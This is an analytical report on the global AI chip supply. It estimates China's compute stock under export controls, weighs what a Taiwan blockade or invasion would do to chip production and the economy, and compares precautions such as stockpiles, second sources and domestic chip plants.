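SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to go from 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year using only Chinese HBM. Nvidia would by then be making the equivalent of nearly 100 million, so Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. The Huawei figure excludes any chips with ordinary memory. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, its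 output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

These estimates help to show how China's stock changed in 2026. If it began the year with 1.8 million H100e at home and lost 9% of them, and smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, it would end the year with:

1.8 × 0.91 + 0.88 (Huawei) + 0.48 (smuggling) + 0.04 (licensed H200s, by Grunewald's estimate) ≈ 3.0 million

Smaller Chinese chip designers might add another 0.1 or 0.2 million. China's stock would then have grown about 1.7-fold while the world's grew 2.5-fold, so its share of the world's stock would have fallen by roughly a third in one year. A complete cut-off would have reduced that share by nearly two thirds.

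### The data center at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds Ascend chips with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The estimate combines company disclosures with satellite images of cooling towers, whose number and size indicate how much heat the chips produce. Blurred fans and clouds of water vapour in the images showed which buildings were running.

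The Horinger data center in China has 7% of the compute of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI). Other Chinese sites may be larger than Horinger. Horinger reached its present size in August 2026, two years after a Google site in Nebraska became the world's largest at that size. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by about 70% in a year and a half, to the equivalent of 141,000 Nvidia H100 chips by early 2028. If the compute of the world's largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time.

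The chips at Horinger also use more electricity for the same compute. The site's computers use 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e before cooling, while a B200 needs around 0.9 kilowatts per H100e with cooling included. China can probably supply the extra power, because it has a strong power industry. The capital cost may matter more. Epoch AI puts it at $6.4 billion for Horinger, while ByteDance's Malaysian project would provide almost exactly the same compute for a reported $2.5 billion, although the two figures may not cover the same things.

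### How far Chinese models trail

China trails America by much less in the quality of its best models than in compute. *US vs China*, an anonymous compilation that cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, puts the gap between the top models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The comparison draws on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, which may miss differences on long and difficult tasks. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the two sides' models as equal, but write that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Both assessments predate autumn 2026, and the leading models change every few months.

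The revenue gap is wider. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and free open models explain some of this gap, but a company that is short of chips also has less computing power to sell.

A large shortage of compute can produce a fairly small delay because everyone's methods are improving. Suppose two developers use equally good methods, and the leader has R times as much compute for training. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of a, the follower's delay is:

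delay in years = ln R ÷ ln (g × a)

With R = 10, g = 2.5 and no algorithmic progress, the follower is 2.5 years behind. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, the delay falls to about 1.1 years. The follower can reduce it further by studying what the leader has published. If China's compute keeps growing 1.7-fold a year and the world's 2.5-fold, the formula implies that the delay grows by only a little over two months a year. The controls could therefore be working even if the gap is narrow in 2026, and their effect would take several more years to become obvious.

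### Have the controls slowed China or spurred it on?

The clearest evidence that export controls slowed Chinese AI development comes from DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. The same developers worked on both attempts, so the hardware and its software must explain most of the difference.

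McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its export controls. A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has an interest in saying so, and its 2026 output does not support the claim.

Those who think the controls backfired point to what Chinese developers did with fewer chips. For example, SemiAnalysis reports that these developers process many users' requests together and separate the stages of inference so that each can run on suitable hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the chip shortage to a wave of efficient open models and to the first training runs on Chinese chips.

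Chinese developers' efficiency gains narrow the gap with American companies less than they seem to. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them too, on far more chips. A developer that gets more from each chip also gains more from having extra ones.

The argument about domestic industry is stronger in the long run. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, partly because few leading developers have used it. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips now find CANN's faults and help fix them, which could make Huawei's Ascend chips improve faster than their specifications suggest. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible.

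The amount of compute is at least sufficient. If each accelerator is half as fast as an H100, the cluster equals about 25,000 H100s. The 2.79 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model would take:

2,790,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 112 hours

Even at a third of DeepSeek's efficiency, a run of that size would finish in two weeks. Meituan's larger model would need more. The hard part is making 50,000 chips work together without constant failures.

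Such claims are difficult to check. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable developer, Zhipu, whose training documents name Huawei's Ascend chips, and at least 40% of leading models came with no information about hardware. Chinese companies' purchases are more revealing. They still choose Nvidia when they can get it, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted. That suggests the domestic industry has so far reduced the damage but not eliminated it.

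### Chips, money, talent and algorithms

China would probably have less AI compute than the United States even without export controls, so the whole gap should not be attributed to them. American private investment in AI is about 12 times China's, according to *Will China win the AI race?* from King's College London. A Chinese state fund of about $138 billion narrows that difference, but it also has to pay for other technologies, such as quantum computing.

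For the largest Chinese companies, however, chips seem to be a tighter limit than money. ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell to it, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. At around $40,000 for one of Nvidia's current chips, that would buy:

$14 billion ÷ $40,000 = 350,000 chips ≈ 800,000 H100e

So one company was ready to buy nearly as much compute as Huawei will make all year. Some of the budget would have gone to networking and other equipment, and Nvidia might not have had that many chips to sell. Even so, export controls and Beijing's own import limits clearly kept the company from buying a large amount of compute.

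Talent and algorithms are harder to measure, but Europe offers a rough comparison. French and German companies could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period, yet the European Union has less than 5% of the world's leading AI compute, and its developers generally trail China's. Europe had access to chips but less money for AI and fewer large technology companies to spend it. China has the companies, the engineers and a large home market. Its developers have stayed close to the Americans with perhaps an eighth of the world's compute, so they must be making up for much of the shortage with skill, published research and rented chips. A country without those strengths would probably fall behind faster after the same cut-off.

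## What would a crisis over Taiwan do to the supply of AI chips?

A crisis over Taiwan could stop chip deliveries to nearly every country at once, whereas export controls have mostly cut off one country at a time. Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, says in the interview *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* that TSMC makes 99% of the chips used to train frontier AI models. He adds that China could interrupt Taiwan's exports without invading.

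On December 29, 2025, Chinese forces simulated a total blockade of Taiwan in their most extensive drills around the island so far, according to Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (2026). Bloomberg Economics (2026) considers a war or a full blockade unlikely for now, though it thinks the risk of conflict is rising. It expects tensions to grow without a major crisis, which would reduce world output by only about 0.2% in the first year.

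### What would stop first

In a quarantine, China would claim the right to inspect traffic to and from Taiwan and turn some of it back. Its coast guard would probably carry out most of the inspections, using customs law as a pretext. If the inspections covered only ships, AI chips could still leave by air. Nvidia is making about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If each weighed a kilogram with its packing, a cargo plane carrying 100 tonnes could move them all in about 60 flights. Taiwan's fuel arrives by sea, however, so it would still be subject to inspection. Bloomberg Economics thinks China might also make planes land on the mainland for inspection, in which case its customs officers could hold AI chips and let other cargo through.

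A blockade would stop exports of finished chips on the first day, but the factories could keep running for a while. Natural gas would run out first. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in a 2025 war game that Taiwan's gas would last about 10 days, its coal seven weeks and its oil 20 weeks. Gas generates roughly 30–40% of Taiwan's electricity, and TSMC uses about 8% of the total. The government could therefore keep TSMC running without gas by cutting off other users, though it would also have to supply hospitals, water pumps and the military. Chemicals, gases and spare parts would run short too, but TSMC does not publish how much of each it holds.

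Taiwan's chip plants could lose power, data links and staff within days of an invasion. Bloomberg Economics expects an invasion to involve missile strikes, cyberattacks and cuts to undersea cables. Many military targets are close to industrial areas, so even precise strikes might damage chip plants. Engineers might also refuse to work during a siege.

A deliberate halt by Taiwan's government would do the least physical damage. Finished chips would pile up in warehouses, and exports could resume as soon as the government lifted the halt. An American halt would probably mean withholding machines, parts, software and servicing from Taiwan's plants. Bloomberg Economics suggests that the United States might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took control of the chip industry there. Production would then decline over months as machines broke down.

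The table gives rough judgments of the timing.

| Event | What stops first | When TSMC's production stops | Unfinished wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Some fuel and chemical shipments | Perhaps never | Mostly finished and exported |
| Blockade | Exports of finished chips | After weeks or a few months | Finished and stored, or spoiled if power fails |
| Invasion | Power, data links and staff | Within days | Mostly lost |
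| Halt by Taiwan | Exports of finished chips | It need not stop | Finished and stored |
| US halt in supplies to Taiwan | Equipment servicing and software support | After months | Finished at first, with more defects later |

### The chips already in production

A great deal of compute is inside Taiwan's factories at any moment. Designers are selling AI chips equivalent to about 30 million H100s in 2026, and a chip takes about 16 weeks to go from fabrication to shipment:

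30 million × 16 ÷ 52 ≈ 9 million H100e

That is nearly a fifth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2026. A blockade would trap most of it on the island. If the power stayed on, TSMC could finish these chips and ship them later, but a sudden power cut would ruin many of the wafers.

Bloomberg Economics expects stocks of chips outside Taiwan to run out within weeks. AI chips already in server factories in Mexico or the United States would keep reaching data centers for perhaps another month or two. Buyers install AI chips as fast as they can get them, so few hold a reserve.

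The length of the disruption would depend heavily on whether the factories kept running. Suppose a blockade lasts three months. If production continued, customers would wait three months and then receive the stored chips all at once. If the plants had gone idle, Bloomberg Economics thinks restarting exports could take months. With two months to restart the machines and four to make a new batch, customers would wait:

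3 + 2 + 4 = 9 months

After an invasion, they might have to wait for new plants, which take about four years to build.

### How chipmakers coped with the Hormuz crisis

Taiwan's energy supply came under milder pressure in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. The closure blocked about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose about 70%.

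Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted in April that AI chip production would continue because chipmakers could outbid other users. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, and its operating profit was more than 50% of revenue. If nothing else changed, electricity would wipe out that profit only when its price reached about:

1 + 50 ÷ 3 ≈ 18 times the old level

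Helium was similar. By one estimate the chip industry uses 24% of the world's helium, and about two thirds of the world's supply was still available. South Korea said it had enough to last through June, almost three months. Taiwan's government said a "major" gas-producing country had promised to meet the island's needs.

TSMC earned nearly $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so the prediction seems to have been right. But money solved the problem because sellers elsewhere could still deliver. In a blockade of Taiwan, TSMC could offer 18 times the normal price for gas and still not get a tanker into port. Invezz quotes Freymann as saying that a serious Taiwan crisis would make Hormuz "look manageable".

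### Estimates of the economic loss

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year. The table shows its estimates of lost output.

| Economy | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

South Korea would lose 23% in a war, Japan 14.7% and the European Union 10.9%.

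The model adds up damage from lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. Losing Taiwan removes 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for older ones. Bloomberg Economics assumes that production in industries that use chips falls almost as much as their chip supply, because a phone or car cannot be finished without all its chips. This assumption is the s = 0 case of the production function used earlier for Germany's gas. In a blockade, output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%.

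In a war, the model also assumes that all trade between the United States and China stops. It assumes that China, which has 32% of the world's capacity for older chips, withholds them, so that production outside China falls by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other industries that use chips. Chinese industry suffers less because those chips stay in China.

Both scenarios last a full year so that they can be compared with others, although Bloomberg Economics expects a real blockade to end much sooner and considers a war of a few months plausible. The totals are therefore too high for a short crisis. But the American figure leaves out a Chinese ban on critical minerals, and a collapse in AI stocks and investment could be worse than the model assumes. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15% of its output.

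The estimated loss for China is particularly sensitive to assumptions. Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (2024) estimated that a war would reduce China's output by 16.7%, but an estimate published two years later put the loss at 11%. The estimated American loss hardly changed.

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Lost output would be lower, since companies can recover some of that activity by finding other suppliers. Rhodium Group also warned that crucial data on the chip supply chain are not public. A 2023 working paper from the US International Trade Commission, summarised by ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, found that a significant disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59%. The increase for AI chips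 would probably be far larger, because there would be almost none to buy.

### Epoch AI's study of exposure

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a study by Daniel Carey that compares how much China and the United States depend on chips. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. These tables can reveal chips that a company buys without knowing it. Suppose chips make up 2% of a carmaker's costs and electronic parts make up another 10%. If chips are 20% of the cost of those parts, the carmaker's total dependence on chips is:

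2% + 10% × 20% = 4%

Economists extend this calculation through every layer of suppliers with a standard formula:

x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

Here f is what final buyers want from each industry, A lists what each industry needs from the others to produce a dollar of output, I is the identity matrix, and the result, x, is the total production required. A researcher can then remove Taiwan's chips from the tables and follow the shortage from one industry to the next.

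Carey models two shocks, the loss of Taiwan's chips and a decoupling in which rival economies stop trading with each other. He estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. China's larger manufacturing sector probably explains much of the difference. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's, and Chinese factories put imported chips into a large share of the world's phones and computers.

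Bloomberg Economics' figures for a blockade imply almost the same ratio, although they measure lost output:

8.9 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 2.8

Its war scenario gives a ratio of only 1.7. A 2022 study for the American chip industry's trade association gives about 1.5, with output falling 16% in China and 11% in the United States, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Finviz. China loses more in all these estimates, but how much more depends on what else goes wrong at the same time.

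### What the tables leave out

Input-output tables represent AI poorly. Many of them combine chips with other electronics, though the OECD paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* tries to solve this with new data that treat semiconductors separately. The tables are also published years after the period they cover. Bloomberg Economics uses the ones for 2022, when companies had only a small fraction of the AI chips they have today.

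Accounting rules cause another problem. When Microsoft buys a GPU for a data center, the tables record it as an investment, because the chip will last for years, and not as an input to Microsoft's cloud services. An industry can therefore depend completely on AI chips while the tables list hardly any among its inputs.

This matters most for the United States. Emberland (2026), in *Taiwan semiconductor supply chain*, reports that 94% of American GPU imports came from Taiwan as of January 2026. Suppose Taiwan's output stopped at the end of 2026 and nothing replaced it for a year. The United States has roughly 72% of the world's 50 million H100e, or 36 million. With 9% of chips failing, it would have:

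36 × 0.91 ≈ 33 million H100e

China has about 3.0 million at home, and SMIC makes most of Huawei's newer chips on the mainland. If Huawei kept up its 2026 output, China would have:

3.0 × 0.91 + 0.9 ≈ 3.6 million H100e

In a crisis, the American lead would shrink from 12 times China's compute to 9 times. Without one, the lead would grow to about 18 times China's compute if the American stock grew 2.5-fold and China's 1.7-fold. So although China would lose more of its economic output, the United States would lose more of its advantage in AI. The calculation may overestimate China's compute, because Huawei still uses foreign memory that would be hard to get in a war.

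The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. It argues that a war would cut off everyone's supply of Taiwanese chips, while Chinese production would be hard to stop without bombing the factories. It also argues that China would probably gain little by capturing TSMC, because much of the company's advantage is its engineers' knowledge.

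### The silicon shield

Some people think Taiwan's chips make a Chinese attack less likely. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" for this idea in a 2001 book, according to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy*. They argue that China would hesitate to attack because its own factories need Taiwanese chips, and that the United States would defend Taiwan because American companies need them too.

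The fact that China has not attacked Taiwan is weak evidence that the shield works. Bloomberg Economics offers another explanation, that American intervention could defeat an invasion and failure would be catastrophic for the Communist Party. The party also ties its legitimacy to unification. A government with that much at stake might accept a deep recession, as Russia accepted the loss of most of its gas trade with Europe.

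Dependence may also disappear once the dependent side starts to worry about it. In 1861 the Confederate states expected Britain's need for cotton to bring it into the American Civil War on their side. But British mills had large stocks and later bought more from India and Egypt, and Britain stayed out. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) describes a similar danger for Taiwan, whose central position is pushing allies and rivals to reduce their reliance on it.

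TSMC's new American plants have sharpened this disagreement. If those plants eventually meet American demand, the United States may have less reason to defend Taiwan. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues instead that integrating Taiwanese production into the American economy gives Washington more reason to prevent any disruption. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) also predicts that closer cooperation will deepen American interest in Taiwan's security. Both are probably right for the next few years, because most chips made in Arizona still need packaging in Taiwan.

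Goldstein (2026), in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, agrees that the plants could draw the United States into a war, and he worries about them for that reason. He thinks TSMC's $250 billion investment in ten plants may come to look like a bribe. He argues that protecting chip factories cannot justify fighting a nuclear power near its own coast. If enough American voters agree with him, the second part of the shield is weaker than it looks in Taipei.

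### Pham and Scholten on foreign inputs

In a 2026 study in the *Review of International Political Economy*, the political scientists Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten find that trade still prevents war, but that the kind of goods traded matters more than the amount. Trade deters conflict most when it involves goods that only one company or country can supply and that nobody can replace.

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) distinguishes goods that depend on foreign inputs from resources that an invader can take. Japan seized oil fields in South-east Asia during the Second World War because whoever held the land could pump the oil. The paper argues that if TSMC could make chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, this would invite an invasion, since China could capture the plants and run them.

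TSMC needs American design software, Japanese chemicals, and EUV machines from ASML, which contain German lasers and optics. An invader who took the factories would lose these supplies. Pham and Scholten therefore credit the whole network of suppliers with deterring an attack. They call it a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

Pham and Scholten think American policy is weakening this protection. Export controls have deprived China of ASML's best machines, so China would now lose less by invading. The controls also encourage China to develop substitutes, although they cite assessments that a working Chinese EUV machine is unlikely before 2030. Pham and Scholten admit that their advice to preserve interdependence assumes the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects a war soon might reasonably prefer to keep the technological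 lead that the controls provide.

Their argument explains well why China could not gain much by capturing TSMC, but it explains less convincingly why China would not attack, because Beijing's main reasons for wanting Taiwan predate the chip industry. A pattern found across many countries is also limited evidence about a dispute in which one side denies that the other is a country. And if China came to care mostly about the AI race, it might be quite satisfied with an outcome in which no one could use the factories.

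### Disabling the factories

The loss of foreign supplies would probably be enough to stop a captured factory, but its machines might also be disabled directly. In May 2024 Bloomberg News reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could do this, and the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risk. Both companies declined to comment.

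Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because its plants depend on a constant connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. If China seized the plants, a switch would mainly make them fail sooner, though it might deny China several months of production from parts and chemicals already on the island.

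American proposals have gone much further. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued in a US Army journal in 2021 that a credible plan to destroy TSMC's plants would help deter an invasion. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States would never let China take the factories, and compared the situation to Britain's 1940 attack on the French fleet, which kept the ships out of German control. *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the United States has also considered evacuating TSMC's engineers or sending troops to protect the plants.

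Taiwanese officials dislike proposals to destroy the island's chip plants. Chen Ming-tong, then the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that destroying them was unnecessary because they could not operate without foreign parts. In 2023 the defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up Taiwan's facilities.

ASML could unlock a disabled machine if Taiwan survived a war, but bombing the plants would guarantee the loss of the world's main source of AI chips, whoever won. Threatening to bomb them also deters China only if China wants the plants, and the Taiwanese would learn from the threat that their ally might destroy their largest industry.

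### Who would have leverage over whom

Taiwan could threaten to withhold chips from the United States to get military help, but it would struggle to make the threat credible. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and TSMC earns about three quarters of its revenue from North American customers. An unspoken warning that the chips will stop if Taiwan falls is more credible, because it would require no action by Taiwan. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends that Washington use the dependence on Taiwan's chips to argue for stability, both at home and in Beijing.

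If Taiwan's output disappeared, the United States would have strong leverage over its allies. It could use priority orders to claim production at TSMC's Arizona plants and at Intel, and American companies already own most of the world's installed AI chips. A German or Indian company that could no longer buy accelerators would have to rent them, usually from an American cloud company. Washington could decide which countries got access and what it wanted in return.

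The allies would have some bargaining power, however, because the remaining plants could not make modern AI chips without memory, most of which comes from South Korea, or maintain their EUV machines without ASML. South Korea would also have a lot of unsold memory, since TSMC normally packages it in Taiwan. An agreement to share the remaining supply would benefit both sides, but they would have to negotiate it during a war.

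China has power over what Taiwan imports. Ships bringing gas and chemicals have to pass close to the Chinese navy, and China refines many of the minerals that chipmakers use. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) treats Chinese control over some of these gases and minerals as a serious source of leverage. China has already used export controls against Taiwan on a small scale. In July 2025 it banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese organisations, mostly in aerospace and shipbuilding, but did not target the chip industry.

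Beijing would gain the most leverage by controlling Taiwan's exports while the factories still worked. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a tabletop exercise on this problem with US officials. Its report *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that the United States would generally have no good options after either a peaceful or a contested unification without earlier investment in other factories. Chips might keep flowing after a peaceful unification, but Beijing would decide who received them.

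China could gain some of the same power through a quarantine, without taking the island. Its inspectors could release chips bound for countries that stayed neutral and delay chips bound for countries that did not, and China could change the policy within a day. It could then offer each government chips in exchange for neutrality, which it could not do if an invasion wrecked the factories.

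## What can a dependent country do to reduce the risk?

An American export ban, a blockade of Taiwan and a cancelled cloud account would each deprive a dependent country of something different, so no single precaution protects against all three. The table compares the main options for a country with 100,000 H100e, about 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. The costs and times are approximate.

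| Precaution | Cost | Time to take effect | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | About $160 million for a year's failures | Months | Loss of repairs |
| Domestic servers running open models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars (Woodward and Rogoyski) | Up to a year | Loss of foreign models and cloud accounts |
| Reserve of installed chips | $2–3 billion for a year's growth | One to three years | Loss of rented compute; a halt in chip deliveries |
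| Second chip designer | Rewriting software, and sometimes weaker chips | One to three years | Refusal by one company |
| Leading-edge chip plant | $20 billion or more | Four years with an experienced foundry, perhaps ten without | A crisis over Taiwan, if packaging is available elsewhere |
| Access agreement | Investment pledges and policy concessions | Months | Licensing delays and quotas |
| Power to retaliate | Little until used, then losses on both sides | About six months in the EU | Threats meant to win a concession |

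### Stockpiles, reserves and spare parts

Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. A barrel of oil does the same work after five years in storage. A stored AI chip also keeps its speed, but it becomes a smaller part of what a country needs to keep up. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the growth of the world's AI compute at about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold historically. With 9% of chips failing each year, a country that wants to keep pace for one year without deliveries needs a stockpile of:

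100,000 × (2.2 − 1 + 0.09) = 129,000 H100e

The stockpile has to be larger than all the compute the country has installed. It would take about 57,000 B200s, each counted as 2.27 H100e. At $40,000 per chip, they would cost about $2.3 billion, before servers and networking. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold instead, the country would need 159,000 H100e.

Holding the chips is expensive too. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance was falling by about 30% a year. If the stockpile loses value at that rate and the government borrows at 5%, a year of storage costs:

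$2.3 billion × (30% + 5%) ≈ $0.8 billion

The stockpile would also have to more than double every year to keep covering twelve months. A stockpile equal to the previous year's purchases, about 59,000 H100e, would let the country keep pace with the rest of the world for little more than six months.

In a shortage, stored chips may lose less value than this. GPU rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, so a government that had bought chips a year earlier could have sold them at a good price. But a government that tries to build a stockpile during a shortage has to queue with other buyers, and may leave fewer chips for its own companies.

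Installing the reserve and using it for work that can wait is usually better. At 0.9 kilowatts per H100e, 129,000 H100e need about 116 megawatts, and the electricity costs roughly $100 million a year at $100 per megawatt-hour. Renting out half the capacity at $2 an hour per H100e would bring in about $1.1 billion a year, more than the electricity and holding costs combined. In a crisis, the government could move hospitals or the military onto these chips. Displaced customers would object, so their contracts would have to allow the move from the start.

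Stockpiling spare parts is the cheapest protection. Replacing the chips that fail in a year would take about 9,000 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $160 million. The country would also need spare power supplies, pumps and optical cables.

### Second sources

A ministry that buys half its chips from Nvidia and half from AMD still has a supplier if Nvidia refuses to sell to it, but it loses both if TSMC stops production. TSMC also makes Google's and Amazon's chips, and all of these chips need memory from the same three companies. A second designer therefore mainly protects against one company's prices, delays or technical problems.

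A second foundry would help more, but few AI chips have one. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to pay Samsung $16.5 billion to make its AI6 chip in Texas. Tesla designed it for its own cars, robots and computers, so the contract gives other buyers no immediate alternative to Nvidia. The contract does give Samsung a reason to improve its process for large AI processors, though Samsung would still need ASML's machines.

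Buying Chinese chips avoids reliance on American designers and, increasingly, on TSMC. However, Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet China's own demand, and BIS has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere may break American law. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend processors. Her office withdrew the statement within about a day, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. A buyer might also end up dependent on China instead of the United States.

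Finding a second source of AI models is much easier, because a country can download an open model and run it on its own servers. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, though it will fall behind newer ones. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping copies of the weights instead of relying on a website to supply them later. They point to reports in July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open models.

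### Plants at home

Governments have spent heavily on chip plants since 2021, but so far only the United States has gained a new domestic source of leading AI processors.

| Program | Public support | Results |
|---|---|---|
| United States: CHIPS Act, 2022 | $39 billion for manufacturing | TSMC makes 4-nanometre AI processors in Arizona |
| EU: Chips Act, 2023 | €43 billion sought from public and private sources | No leading-edge AI processors; TSMC's Dresden plant is due to start in 2027 |
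| Japan: Rapidus, founded 2022 | About ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) planned through fiscal 2027 | A 2-nanometre prototype in 2025; volume production planned for 2027 |
| India: Semiconductor Mission, 2021 | ₹760 billion (about $10 billion when announced) | Packaging and testing; the first large wafer plant will make 28-nanometre and older chips |

TSMC's Arizona project received $6.6 billion in American grants, but the company has promised far more of its own money. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and its government offered credit guarantees for another $250 billion. In return, Washington promised to lower tariffs. While building an American plant, a Taiwanese company could import chips equal to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the new chip tariffs. Once the plant was finished, the limit would fall to 1.5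 times its capacity.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expected the United States to have about 15% of the two countries' combined advanced capacity in 2030 and 20% in 2036. Even 15% could supply many American AI chips in an emergency if phone makers gave up their share. Packaging would still limit output, and the American company Amkor does not expect to start production at its Arizona packaging plant until 2028.

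Europe has achieved less. The EU wants 20% of the world's chip market by 2030, but its auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission forecast only 11.7%. Intel cancelled a plant in Magdeburg that year, although Germany had offered it about €10 billion. Japan's Rapidus has made more technical progress than many expected, but it has never run a factory at commercial scale and still has to win large customers.

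Many governments have turned to data centers instead, because these are quicker to build. The EU wants four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, and it would import the processors. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster that size at $3–5 billion, so five would cost $15–25 billion. They also cite an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. About 70% of the projects involve a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

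*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares foreign companies' sale of "sovereign" AI to twentieth-century oil concessions in the Middle East, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land in nominally sovereign countries. It warns that the sellers can define "sovereign" to suit themselves. But AI buyers look weaker than the oil states, which eventually took over their oil fields, which kept producing. A government that seized a foreign company's data center would get chips that become outdated within a few years, and would probably lose its supplier.

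Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. This is plausible if Europeans own and operate the machines, but less so if American cloud companies do. A larger share is also hard to gain because the rest of the world is adding compute too. In the forecast, Europe's AI data centers grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, yet Europe's share of the world total ends only slightly above today's 5%.

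### Could the Netherlands or South Korea retaliate?

Several dependent countries control something that AI chipmakers need. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japan makes most of the photoresist. Japan's Ajinomoto also makes the insulating film used in the base of nearly every advanced processor.

South Korea could disrupt supply fastest because manufacturers attach memory to the processor late in production. If it halted memory exports, chip deliveries would fall within two or three months. If the Netherlands blocked new EUV machines, existing plants would keep running and only their expansion would be affected. Stopping ASML from repairing the machines already in those plants would reduce chip output sooner.

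None of these governments could easily withhold supply from only one country. South Korea's memory goes to Taiwan for packaging, so withholding it would leave every buyer short, including South Korean companies. To single out American customers, Seoul would have to claim authority over the finished chips, as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML makes light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and both Japan and South Korea rely on American troops.

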